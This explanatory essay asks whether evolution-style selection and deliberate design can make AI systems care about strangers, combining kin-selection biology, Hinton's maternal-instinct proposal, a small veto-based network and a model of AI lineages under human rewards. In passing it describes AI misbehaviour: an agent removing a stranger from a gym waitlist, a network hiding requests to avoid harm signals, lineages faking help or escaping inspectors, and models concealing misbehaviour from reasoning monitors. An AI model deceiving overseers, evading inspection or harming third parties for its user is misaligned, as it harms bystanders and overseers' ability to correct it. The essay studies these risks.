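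The genetics of extreme sociability does not establish that breeders can produce goodwill toward everyone. *Homozygosity for Mobile Element Insertions Associated with WBSCR17 Could Predict Success* concerns DNA insertions linked to unusually sociable behavior in dogs, and their possible use in picking candidates for assistance-dog training. The gene WBSCR17 is named after Williams-Beuren syndrome, a human condition that often makes people exceptionally friendly to strangers. The study had genetic samples from 837 dogs and behavioral questionnaires for 228 of them. The questions that best matched extreme sociability concerned attachment, attention-seeking and distress at separation, which largely reflect how a dog behaves with its owner. A dog that can't bear to be left alone may still growl at visitors. Even a dog that happily greets every stranger gives up nothing for them, so this kind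 of friendliness isn't yet care.

Guide dogs come closer to serving people other than the breeder. Fear often causes them to fail their training. *Holding back the genes* gives heritabilities of 0.46 for fear and 0.44 for success in training, and breeding programs have used this heritability to raise their success rates. The organization that breeds the dogs selects them, but they benefit blind people who may have had no part in the selection. Passersby also benefit, since a frightened dog in a crowded station is a danger to them. Selectors can therefore breed for the good of others if they want to.

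Livestock guardian dogs show how much rearing can add to breeding. Charles Darwin described shepherds in Uruguay in the 1830s who took puppies from their mothers very young, had ewes suckle them, and kept them away from other dogs and the family's children. The grown dogs stayed with the flock and defended it. Most were castrated, so they could leave no descendants. Breeding can make a dog more watchful or less inclined to chase sheep, but the puppy has to learn which animals to protect, and one that grows up in a house may guard the household instead. The sheep neither choose nor reward the dogs. They are protected because the shepherd values them, which is also why a dog may bite a hiker who strays into the flock.

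### Whether loyalty to one principal is desirable

In law, an agent acts for a principal and owes that person loyalty. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner proposed that designers apply a similar idea to AI systems that advise people or act for them. They worried that an assistant may seem to work for its user while serving the company that sells it. A travel assistant, for instance, might steer its user toward the hotel that pays the highest commission. A loyal assistant would put the user's interests first, as a good lawyer or doctor does, and the company would have to disclose any conflict of interest.

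An agent loyal to its user, as a lawyer is to a client, would protect the people whom a paying company or a developer might leave out. That loyalty could have limits, as a lawyer's does. A lawyer may argue hard for a guilty client but may not forge evidence. Similarly, an agent could try every legitimate way to get its user into a full gym class without tampering with other people's bookings. However, even lawful loyalty works best when both sides have it. A tenant with no agent, or a cheap one, would be at a disadvantage against a landlord with an excellent one.

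Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, by contrast, worry about principals who are already powerful. They argued in 2025 that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could help those leaders seize control of a country. People who attempt a coup have so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed one person would remove that obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties, which a developer could build into models that the army or the government later adopts.

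An AI's loyalty protects an ordinary user against a powerful company, but it would remove a check on a head of state's power. Both proposals are compatible with an AI that is loyal to its principal within the law and refuses to help anyone take power illegally. Selection makes that limit hard to sustain, because a leader planning a coup would replace an AI that refused to help, and a user with a grudge might abandon one that wouldn't blackmail their boss. The limit would hold only if principals couldn't get an AI without it, so courts, regulators or the owners of data centers would need some control over which AIs run. They would then be selecting AIs too, and would have their own reasons to leave some people out of the AIs' care.

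## The view that evolved care can grow to include strangers

People sometimes donate a kidney to a stranger who will probably never repay them, which kinship and reciprocity would not predict. One explanation is that people evolved a drive to look after infants, and that this drive responds to signs of need in anyone. Another is that people can reason about whom to help, and may conclude that their own family or group has no special claim. If care can extend to strangers in either way, AIs might come to care about people who have no influence over which AIs survive.

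### Why a drive for infants might reach others

Selection can favor a mother who helps every infant she hears crying if most of them are her own. Suppose nine out of ten are hers and the tenth is unrelated. Her average relatedness to them is 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.45, so Hamilton's rule favors help whose benefit is more than about 2.2 times its cost. If she helped only her own, the threshold would be 2 times. Telling the infants apart would gain her little, so selection could leave her with a broad drive to help. Animals that adopt or feed unrelated young may be acting on a drive like this.

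Care this broad lasts only while it takes little from the carer. If only one in ten of the crying infants a mother heard were her own, average relatedness would be 0.05, the benefit to the infant would have to exceed 20 times the loss to the mother, and selection would favor choosier mothers. People have lived in cities full of strangers for only a few hundred generations, which may not be long enough for selection to narrow the drive to care. Hendrycks points out that several AI generations could pass within minutes, so selection could remove misdirected care from AIs far sooner than from people.

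### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AIs a drive like this on purpose. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He didn't think people should respond by trying to dominate such AIs (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and that an AI that didn't parent people would replace them.

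In a December 2025 interview that Hejuan Zhao (2025) describes, Hinton explained how that control works. He said evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for nurturing it, and she genuinely cares. At a Toronto conference in spring 2026, according to BetaKit, he said that people must make AIs care more about humans than about themselves, and that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones. He called this "the best I can do here, so far."

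An AI that can rewrite its own code could delete its instinct to care. Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to, as *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports from an October 2026 festival in Tenerife. A mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't give up the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer without it.

This is a good argument about an AI that already cares, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's worry that less caring AIs would outcompete that AI. Human mothers who ignored crying babies left fewer descendants, which kept the instinct to respond common. Selection works against AIs that ignore people in a similar way only while people still control which AIs run. Caring AIs might take over that role by holding rogue ones back, as Hinton hopes, but they would have to remain powerful enough to do it.

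### Who would be the child?

A mother's care for her own child sometimes harms other people's children. She might ask a friend on the school board to get her son a place that another boy would have had. Bird's agent did something similar when it removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list. If every user had an AI that cared for them as a mother does, strangers might be worse off than with ordinary assistants, because a devoted mother may go further for her child than an employee would for a customer.

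Hinton answers that the babies are "us", apparently meaning everyone. But even a mother can't give all her children everything they need, and evolution has not made parents impartial. *Recreating the caring drive*, an older proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that animals short of resources may raise one of their young and let the others die. An AI that treated eight billion people as its children would constantly have to settle conflicts among them, and maternal instinct offers little guidance on how to do this fairly.

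In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse argues that care is ethical only if it also answers to the claims of other people. Rousse uses "care" more broadly, for the way people and projects come to matter to someone, and considers it morally neutral, since drug cartels also care about their business. By this standard, an AI with stronger maternal feelings would still need some way of giving weight to people outside the family.

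Rousse also draws on the writer Brian Christian, who argues that good carers sometimes act against what a person wants in the moment for that person's wider good. This makes it less clear that babies control their mothers, since a baby's crying gets its mother's attention but doesn't stop her from having it vaccinated.

### A network that learned to bring water

In November 2025, Hinton was asked whether work on his proposal had begun and answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes that answer and describes a small working version. In this version, the roles are reversed at first, so the AI is the child. Another network, the mother, raises it to care about other people and then leaves.

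The AI's world begins with two simulated people, Anna and Béla. One may ask for water, which the AI must bring within two steps. The AI can instead continue a task of its own that earns more reward. Balogh compares this to a child who would rather keep playing a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the AI has to replace it before serving.

The AI learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by the worst harm that would follow even if it acted as well as possible afterward. Poisoning someone scores 0, letting a request lapse scores 0.2, and avoiding all harm scores 1. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Continuing to play harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so it scores 0.2. Only replacing the water scores 1. A veto then blocks every action that scores below 0.5. If no action reaches 0.5, the veto blocks all but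 the highest-scoring ones. The AI uses its own reward only to choose among the remaining actions.

Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. The AI gets a reward of 3 for bringing someone water. If the penalty for harm were 100, the AI would let the person go thirsty whenever its own task had a reward above 103. The veto prevents this however large the reward is.

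This is care in the sense of giving something up for someone else, here a large share of the reward. Balogh compared versions of the AI across 162 starting situations, some from the water world and some from a second world where the harm is a hurtful word. With the veto, the AI caused no avoidable harm and earned an average reward of 22.73. Without it, the AI earned 68.67 and caused avoidable harm in 144 of the situations. Selection for reward alone would therefore favor the version without the veto.

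Whether the AI's care reached new people depended on how Balogh described them to it. A network that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed in a quarter to a third of cases when a newcomer, Cili, needed water. When Balogh used random code names, networks failed with newcomers even after training with ten people. Balogh then replaced names with roles, such as "the person waiting for water", so the network had to learn only 27 values, one for each combination of role and action that mattered. After training with two people, it made no unsafe choice in worlds of up to 128 people.

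Care extended to strangers only because Balogh had decided in advance that one thirsty person counts the same as another. He states that he supplied this symmetry and that the network did not discover it. He also proves that a learner will be indifferent to harm if neither its goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person. When he swapped all the labels for harm and benefit, such a learner developed in exactly the same way.

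The 27 values stopped working when people's needs conflicted. If two people are thirsty and two steps remain, the AI must spend both steps serving them. The old description covered only one of the two requests, so it allowed the AI to play for a step and leave one of them thirsty. Limiting the water caused similar failures, because a drink given to the wrong person might be the last. Balogh could fix this by adding roles, but the failures show that treating each stranger well is different from treating strangers fairly when they compete.

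In another test, Balogh let the AI hide requests. One network had learned from reports of what happened in which hiding was always labeled harmless. It hid requests on nearly every step, with someone waiting about half the time, and caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm. Similarly, a mother who cared only about the sound of crying might shut the nursery door. A second network, which judged actions by people's actual condition, kept harm at the unavoidable level.

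Balogh supports Hinton's claim that an AI can become more capable without losing its care, at least in this small world and as long as nobody tampers with the veto or the rule that protects the scores during later learning. He has no general result on whether the AI would choose to keep the veto and the rule. His network received information about who needs what as part of its input, while a language model would have to recognize this from ordinary speech.

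### Copying the drive, and its substitutes

*Recreating the caring drive* proposes letting care develop in simulated parents and then studying how it works. This is closer to evolution than Balogh's approach, which specified what counts as harm. An agent would first earn reward by surviving. Later, a weaker "baby" agent would appear, and the parent's reward would then depend only on how long the baby lived. If the parent began to protect the baby in ways that also worked in unfamiliar surroundings, researchers would look for the part of its network responsible, rebuild it, and direct it toward humans.

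The proposal gives two reasons to expect maternal care to be more general than a set of nursing routines. First, caring for a baby is complicated. The parent has to track it, guess what it needs and protect it from its own mistakes, so it may have been easier for evolution to make mothers love their babies and work out the details themselves. Second, the drive works in places where it did not evolve, as when stray animals raise their young in modern cities. The proposed training would use ordinary gradient methods, so it would not show that selection preserves such care.

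One commenter on the post objected that people can satisfy the wish to look after small creatures with pets, which are cheaper than babies and stay dependent for longer. The post's author replied that a mother will rarely abandon her baby for something cuter. The commenter granted that attachment lasts, but said that people become just as attached to pets and that future technology might produce substitutes more appealing than any child. Scientific American reports that some people find caring for pets enough to meet their need to nurture, but that pet owners in one study did not treat their animals as children and paid attention to the specific needs of dogs and cats.

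For AIs, the substitutes could include other AIs. An AI that responds to signs of need might prefer a simulated infant that is easy to comfort to a human adult who is hard to please, or might give its time to another AI that pleads convincingly. A drive broad enough to reach strangers could also reach these substitutes. Another commenter suggested aiming the drive specifically at humans. This would help if the AI could reliably tell who is human, and it would include strangers regardless of how needy they seem, but it would not settle whom to help first.

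Another objection in the comments is that human instincts for infant care may be quite simple. Parents may instinctively find a baby's cry unpleasant and its smile pleasant, and learn most of the rest from their culture. If so, recreating the instinct would produce little of what people value in parents, and the wider reach of human care may come more from learned norms. Developers can train AIs on those norms without simulating babies.

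### Whether family feeling needs an ancestry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject some people's hope that AIs will treat humans well because humans are, in a sense, their parents. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but that grown offspring care for their parents in only a few species. Humans came to care for their parents through a particular history that AIs don't share. Children had long childhoods, families stayed together, and grandparents helped raise grandchildren, so people who looked after their parents helped their own relatives survive.

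The argument works well against the hope that AIs will love their makers without anyone arranging it. It is weaker against Hinton, who wants AIs to feel like parents, not children. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, care for the young is far more common than care for parents, so it seems to depend less on unusual circumstances. Hinton also doesn't expect parental care to arise in AIs by itself. AIs have no ancestors that raised helpless young, but that wouldn't stop developers from building it into them.

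Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument also applies to Hinton's view. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet people came to care about things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sex and sweet food, and hardly at all about reproduction itself. They expect that training an AI to love people would likewise give it a distorted form of love. Such an AI might keep people alive against their will, or make one last generation comfortable while preventing it from having children. Its care could extend to everyone, including strangers, and still be disastrous for them.

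However, distortion sometimes helps others. Selection favored mothers who helped their own children, and if some of them also helped a neighbor's orphan, the orphan benefited from the imprecision. People can't count on an AI's care being imprecise in a way that helps them. Hinton's proposal would require developers to specify what the AI should care about and check what it has learned, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that nobody has a reliable way of ensuring this for superintelligent systems.

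### Reasoning toward a wider circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer accepts that human altruism began with kin and partners but argues that reason can extend it further. People who live together have to justify their actions to one another with reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" is not such a reason. They therefore have to count their own interests as no more important than anyone else's. Once they do this within their group, they have no good reason to leave out outsiders. Singer compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator without knowing how far up it goes.

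Hendrycks replies that an AI's intelligence would make it safe for humans only if three things were true: there are moral truths that reason can discover, humans would benefit if AIs applied them, and AIs that knew them would act on them. He thinks each might be true but that it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all three.

Singer's argument may not depend on the first of these conditions. An AI that already cares about its user could extend that care to a stranger for the sake of consistency if it saw no relevant difference between them, even without discovering any moral fact. But people began justifying themselves because they depended on their neighbors' cooperation. A much more powerful AI might not need to justify anything to humans, so it might never begin the reasoning that Singer compares to an escalator.

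Hendrycks questions whether true morality would be good for humans, and his doubts show that an AI's care could also expand past them. He imagines an AI that aims for the greatest total pleasure and decides that humans use too much space and energy, so it replaces them with AIs that can be happy on less. This AI counts everyone's pleasure equally and doesn't favor its own kind. Other moral theories might not protect people either. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Hendrycks observes that people who try this rarely imagine that they might turn out to be a cow, and AIs might likewise fail to imagine that they could be human.

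People often recognize what is right and do something else. Selection could widen this gap between knowing and doing in AIs if users like Bird stop using agents that leave the waiting list alone. However, agents with universal concern have survived in some simulations.

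## Can selection favor care for people who cannot reward it?

A disposition to help strangers will spread among AIs only if the AIs that have it leave more copies than the ones that don't. Gratitude from strangers who have no say in which AIs run can't cause this. Helping them might still do so indirectly, since healthier and richer people buy more AI services. But they would buy from every AI on the market, including the ones that had done nothing for them.

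Suppose four AI lineages have equal shares of a market, with 100 instances each. One uses 5% of its resources to improve public health, which raises demand for all four by 3%. The helpful lineage now has about 98 instances (0.95 × 1.03 × 100), and each of the others has 103. Its market share falls from 25% to about 24%. Even if its work doubled demand and all four lineages grew fast, the helpful one would still have only 95 instances for every 100 of a competitor's.

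### Competition close to home

Biologists know this problem from animals that live among their relatives. In the earlier example of Hamilton's rule, a helper gave up one offspring so that a full sibling could have three more, and half of three exceeds one. This assumes that there is room for the two extra offspring. Suppose there isn't, and they take places that the young of other siblings would have had. The helper then loses two nieces or nephews, which counts as a loss of 2 × 1/2 = 1, and a gain of 0.5 becomes a loss of 0.5. In general, if the displaced young come from parents as closely related to the helper as the recipient is, the balance is

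rb − c − r(b − c) = −(1 − r)c.

The benefit b has dropped out, so no benefit is large enough to make the help pay.

Male fig wasps fight one another for mates. *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* (West, Pen and Griffin, 2002) treats them as an extreme case, in which competition between relatives is so severe that it cancels any selection for altruism between them. In 1992 the theorist Peter Taylor found a similar result under milder conditions. He modeled a population spread over many islands, each with a fixed number of breeding places, where some of the young stay and others leave. If fewer leave, neighbors are more closely related, which favors helping them, but more of the competition for places is also between relatives. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* explains that the two effects exactly cancel, so the rate at which the young leave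 doesn't affect whether altruism evolves.

Biologists dispute how far this result reaches. Whitlock and Van Dyken argue in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (2011) that the cancellation isn't exact even in the island model. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson argue in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* (2013) that competition often favors altruists, because it also sets selfish individuals against each other. But Gardner and West show in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition can favor spite, which means harming oneself in order to harm someone else. An AI lineage competing for a fixed computing budget might likewise gain as much from spoiling a rival's work as from improving its own.

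Selection could still favor care for strangers, but only if someone gives the AIs that help strangers an advantage over the AIs that don't.

### Rewards that depend on behavior

Lo and Zhao's November 2026 model centers on the difference between benefits that all AI lineages share and rewards that favor the helpful ones. An AI instance can either put all its resources into its own replication ("self-directed" behavior) or spend a fraction c of them on a service to people ("aligned" behavior). Each lineage inherits a probability of aligned behavior, and selection acts on that probability.

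People reward an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The reward is worth a fraction B of what an instance normally earns. What matters for selection is how much likelier the aligned instance is to get it:

r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

If people give rewards regardless of behavior, s is 1/2 and r is 0, and if they never make a mistake, both are 1. In an ordinary cycle of training and deployment, an aligned instance therefore gains rB more than a self-directed one but gives up c.

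Occasionally a fault affects a whole lineage at once, perhaps because its instances share a flaw in their weights or depend on the same data center. The instances then need repair to survive. People repair aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s.

Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the level of alignment that selection favors. At s = 1/2, this level is zero, however much people benefit from the service. If s is above 1/2 and rB is at least c, selection favors full alignment. This condition looks like Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. If people target their rewards but the rewards are too small to cover the cost, selection can still favor a lineage in which some instances help.

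### Helping as insurance

That last result comes from the shared failures. Suppose a fully self-directed lineage doubles in every ordinary cycle, and a failure comes once in 20 cycles. Helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. People give no rewards in ordinary cycles, but after a failure they repair every instance that helped and no others. Over 20 cycles, the self-directed lineage doubles 19 times and then dies out. If all instances help, each original instance becomes about 71,000. If half help, the lineage grows almost as fast as a self-directed one and loses half its instances in the failure, but each original instance still becomes about 99,000, the most of the three.

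If p is the probability of a failure in any one cycle, and k is the lineage's ability to repair itself as a fraction of what people can do for it, the share of aligned behavior that selection favors is

p(1 + (1 − s)B) / (c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r,

or zero if this is negative and one if it exceeds one. Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge. It is the value of helping as insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the net cost of helping. The next term, leakage, covers repairs that people give by mistake to instances that didn't help, which makes the insurance partly free. The last term is substitution, since a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people's help.

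With p = 0.05, c = 0.10, no ordinary rewards and no self-repair, perfect targeting gives a share of 50%. At s = 0.8, leakage reduces the share to about 18%. If the lineage can also do a tenth of the repair that people can, the share falls to about 2.5%. Below s = 0.74, selection favors no help, even from a lineage that can't repair itself.

This form of insurance works only if instances of a lineage act independently. Copies of one model may well all do the same thing in the same situation, and Lo and Zhao show in an appendix that in that case selection favors either full alignment or none. With the same numbers and no self-repair, the threshold between the two is about s = 0.88, so the 18% at s = 0.8 would become zero.

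Nobody knows realistic values for these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they chose for illustration, with no ordinary rewards and no self-repair. Selection favored some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations, and in 2.4% it favored enough for the model's human population to survive. With an ordinary reward of B = 0.2, the second figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not forecasts, but they suggest that selection supports care more reliably when people reward it regularly than when it benefits the agent only in emergencies.

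### Users and third parties

Lo and Zhao treat humanity as a single population, so their model doesn't separate the people an AI helps from the people who reward it. The following extension, which is not in their paper, divides people into the AI's users and third parties, meaning anyone else its actions affect. Helping either group costs c = 0.2, and a reward for doing so is worth B = 0.3. Users can usually tell whether an AI has helped them, so s = 0.9 for them. Nobody checks how it treats third parties, so s = 0.5 for them. The last two columns of the table show how many instances each instance leaves after an ordinary cycle, on a scale where an instance that neither helps nor gets a reward leaves 1.

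| Whom the AI could help | s | r | rB | If it helps | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Third parties, unchecked | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Third parties, checked | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.055 | 1.045 |

Selection favors care for users because rB is 0.24, which exceeds the cost of 0.2. It eliminates care for third parties, even though the reward for it is just as large, because an AI that ignores them gets the reward equally often. If someone starts checking and raises s to 0.85, rB for third parties becomes 0.21, and selection favors caring for them too, even if they give the AI nothing.

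Even with checks, though, selection favors care only slightly. Leaving shared failures aside, if AIs that care about third parties start out as common as those that don't, they need about 73 cycles to become twice as common. Lo and Zhao take a cycle to be three months to a year, so this would take 18 to 73 years. Without checks, the caring AIs would fall to half the number of the others in less than four cycles. Small changes in accuracy also have a large effect near the threshold. If 2% of cycles bring a shared failure and the AIs can't repair themselves, the insurance effect sustains a caring share of about 73% at s = 0.8 and none at s = 0.75.

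All this assumes that an AI can treat the two groups differently. An AI that helps everybody alike gets the average of the two results. If it deals with users and unchecked third parties equally often, rB averages 0.12, and selection works against its care for both groups. Selection can sustain its care for everyone only if at least five in six of the people it deals with are users. Similarly, the broad care of the mother who feeds every crying infant could last only while most of the infants were her own.

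The example also leaves out conflicts between the groups. Bird's agent would have had to disappoint Bird to leave the stranger on the waiting list. In a case like that, an agent that cares for a third party also loses the user's reward, and the checks would have to make up for that loss as well.

### Why people might stop checking

People have a personal reason to notice how an AI treats them. A gym member will soon notice if their agent keeps failing to book a class, and they benefit from switching to a better one. Checking whether the agent was fair to other members takes time and benefits only them.

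Lo and Zhao suppose that some people take on the burden of checking what AIs do, while others reward AIs indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AIs, checking is a public good. Checkers bear a burden that the others avoid, so their numbers dwindle, and alignment disappears with them. If checkers get some extra benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people are already doing it.

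The insurance example shows why. Selection favored help only when s was above 0.74. If checkers have an accuracy of 0.95 and everyone else 0.5, more than 54% of people have to check before AIs become more helpful. A campaign that persuaded 40% of people to check would not make AIs more helpful, and those people would have good reason to stop checking.

In the model, people inherit the habit of checking, and it spreads or dies out over human generations. Actual users could lose interest in an afternoon, so the problem may arise much faster than in the model. But users can also pay a regulator through taxes to check on everyone's behalf, which the model's people can't do. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions like this could change the result.

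### AIs that need people less

Even accurate rewards stop favoring help if AIs no longer need them. Lo and Zhao suppose that a lineage can spend resources either on helping people, who may then repair it after a failure, or on learning to repair itself. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.10, each unit spent on helping earns the lineage nine times as much repair as people give a single instance. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than that, selection shifts all the spending there, and the help stops abruptly. Helping third parties, for whom s = 1/2, earns no extra repair, so selection favors any useful investment in self-repair over helping them.

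Having more AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can provide only a limited amount of repair, each instance gets less as the AIs multiply, but it can still do as much for itself. When a failure comes in 2% of cycles and helping takes 10%, even perfect targeting no longer sustains any help once a lineage can do for itself about a fifth of what people can do for it.

Ordinary rewards are more robust, because when rB is at least c, selection favors full alignment however well AIs can repair themselves. But B is the reward as a fraction of what an AI normally earns, so it falls if AIs earn more from other sources. In the two-group example, suppose AIs earn 50% more this way, while the reward stays the same size and helping still takes a fifth of their resources. B then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, which makes rB 0.16 for users and 0.14 for checked third parties. Both are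 below c, which is still 0.2.

Selection can also undo care that developers have trained into AIs. Lo and Zhao calculate that if helping puts AIs at a 5% disadvantage each cycle and people reward AIs indiscriminately, the number of fully aligned AIs will fall by about 92% relative to self-directed ones over 50 cycles. The decline can be much slower if people still target their repairs. In three simulations where they did, AIs that had become aligned under human control still acted that way at least 87% of the time, on average, over the first 50 cycles after control ended. In the long run, those rates were heading for 48%, 38% and 20%, so such AIs could look far more caring for decades than they would eventually be.

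### Ratings

One way to raise s for third parties is to have someone rate AIs on how they treat people other than their users. Two things can go wrong: the raters may misjudge an AI, or the people who decide which AIs to keep may ignore the rating. Lo and Zhao separate these in an appendix. If raters misjudge a fraction e of AIs, and the people in charge follow the rating with probability f, their formula for s can be rearranged as

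r = (2f − 1)(1 − 2e).

Because the two factors multiply, a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. The checks in the two-group example needed r = 0.7. If raters misjudge one AI in ten, the people in charge have to follow the ratings about 94% of the time to reach that. If raters misjudge more than 15%, even following every rating isn't enough.

The formula assumes that raters misjudge considerate and inconsiderate AIs equally often, which is unlikely when third parties are involved. Someone who drops off a gym's waiting list may assume the class filled up, and never complain. Suppose raters approve 95% of the agents that respect the list and 60% of those that don't, and everyone follows the ratings. Then r is only 0.35, and rB is about half the cost of respecting the list. Raters would do better to inspect a random sample of the gym's booking records than to wait for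 complaints, because an inspection can reveal harm that the victim hasn't noticed.

Getting people to follow the ratings is harder, since a user who benefits from an inconsiderate agent has little reason to give it up. The gym could change this by refusing bookings from agents with poor ratings. Users would then drop those agents because they couldn't book classes, and would protect the other members without intending to. This is indirect reciprocity, with the gym in the position of the neighbors who heard about the shopkeeper's honesty.

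### Liability

Liability gives victims a reason to do some of the checking themselves. If someone whom an agent wrongly removed from a list can claim damages from the agent's developer, they have a personal reason to report the error. In Lo and Zhao's terms, part of the benefit of checking then goes to the person who checks, rather than all of it going to others.

Higher damages aren't always better, though. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces an AI's copies by some fraction if inspectors judge it to be self-directed. An AI lineage can respond by helping, by faking help, or by escaping, which means spreading in ways inspectors don't control. In their example, helping reduces a lineage's copies by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and inspectors make mistakes in 10% of cases. Selection then favors real help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, a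 lineage leaves more copies by staying self-directed and accepting the penalty. Above it, selection favors faking, because inspectors sometimes penalize helpful AIs by mistake, while fakers always pass.

More accurate inspection is the better remedy. In the same example, if inspectors' error rate falls below about 5.6%, no penalty is too severe. But if faking takes fewer resources than helping, selection doesn't favor real help, however severe the penalty. Something similar has happened in training, without selection among lineages. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to conceal it.

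Liability also depends on a victim who can sue. Job applicants marked down by a screening tool may never find out, and people who aren't born yet can't go to court. A regulator could act for them, but it would need its own way to find the harm.

### Selecting whole groups

Ratings and liability both require someone to trace a harm to the AI that caused it. Selecting groups by their overall results avoids this, because a harm that one member does to another lowers the group's score even if nobody knows who did it. Poultry breeders have tried this with hens, which peck one another in shared cages, sometimes to death. Farmers usually trim the hens' beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment with White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected each family as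 a group. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens living alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of this increase came from hens living longer, as average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days. The rate of laying also rose, from 52% to 68%. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

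Because the unselected hens lived alone, Muir's figures don't show how much mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, reports a later comparison of different lines in shared cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of a control line and 89% of a commercial line. The effect is smaller than the fall from 68% to 8.8% suggests, but it is still large.

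Selecting hens individually from the same original population had the opposite effect and made survival worse, as Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recall in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. A hen may do well partly by injuring her cage-mates, so a breeder who picks the most productive hens may be selecting for aggression. A developer who keeps the agents with the most satisfied users could similarly select agents that serve their users partly by harming other people.

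Muir and his colleagues also tested how much relatedness within a group matters. They bred quail for body weight, keeping some in cages of 16 birds with the same father and others in mixed cages. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. In a family cage, a peaceful bird's cage-mates tend to be peaceful too, so peaceful birds share in the success they help produce. Relatedness isn't always necessary, since selecting randomly formed groups of flour beetles for population size also worked. But it would be easy to arrange among AIs, because a developer can fill each group with copies of one model.

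The hens' breeders measured survival and egg production only inside the cage, and the birds' good behavior may not extend much beyond it. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) found that after seven generations of selection, the hens fought less in their home cages than hens of the unselected line they came from. In contests between pairs, however, hens of the two lines did not differ, and the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. In *Neuroendocrine regulation of social stress in two genetic lines of White Leghorn*, Fahey disrupted groups of eight by moving two hens every week. The selected hens had lower mortality and better plumage than commercial hens under the same treatment, so their restraint doesn't seem to require a stable group. But the commercial line's own breeding may explain part of the difference between the lines.

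A developer could apply the same method to gym-booking agents by scoring all the agents at a gym together and keeping or replacing them as a group. The score would measure how satisfied the gym's members were, including members without an agent. An agent would then gain nothing by taking a place from another member. The score would still leave out everyone who doesn't belong to the gym, so the agents might score better by canceling another gym's booking with a popular instructor.

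## How animals recognize whom to care for

A disposition to help relatives can spread only if the help reaches them. Animals can't observe relatedness directly, so they rely on cues that usually accompany kinship, such as a familiar smell or a place in the nest. A non-relative that presents the same cue also receives care. An AI under selection would also have to identify its users, copies or allies by some cue, and if that cue were too broad, its care could extend to others.

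### Place, smell and voice

Bank swallows dig their nest burrows close together in sandbanks. Pfennig and Sherman (1995), in *Kin Recognition*, explain that parents remember where their burrow is and feed any nestling they find there. For about three weeks the chicks can't fly and rarely leave, so parents seldom feed another pair's chick. When the young start flying, the broods mix, but by then each chick has a distinctive call that its parents use to find it.

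*Individual vocal recognition across taxa*, a review of playback experiments, reports that bank swallow parents respond more to their own chicks' calls than to strangers', while barn and tree swallow parents respond equally to both. Barn and tree swallows tend to nest farther apart, and their broods mix less. The standard explanation is that parents evolve to recognize individual young where young mix and feeding the wrong one lowers the parents' reproductive success. Elsewhere, parents do nearly as well by feeding whichever young are in their nest.

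Even a cue that an animal carries on its body may have little to do with its genes. Paper wasps take on the smell of their nest, which comes from its plant fibers and the secretions of the wasps that built it. Young wasps that experimenters kept away from their nest later accepted relatives and non-relatives alike. Wasps that spent their early life with another colony's nest treated that colony's members as kin.

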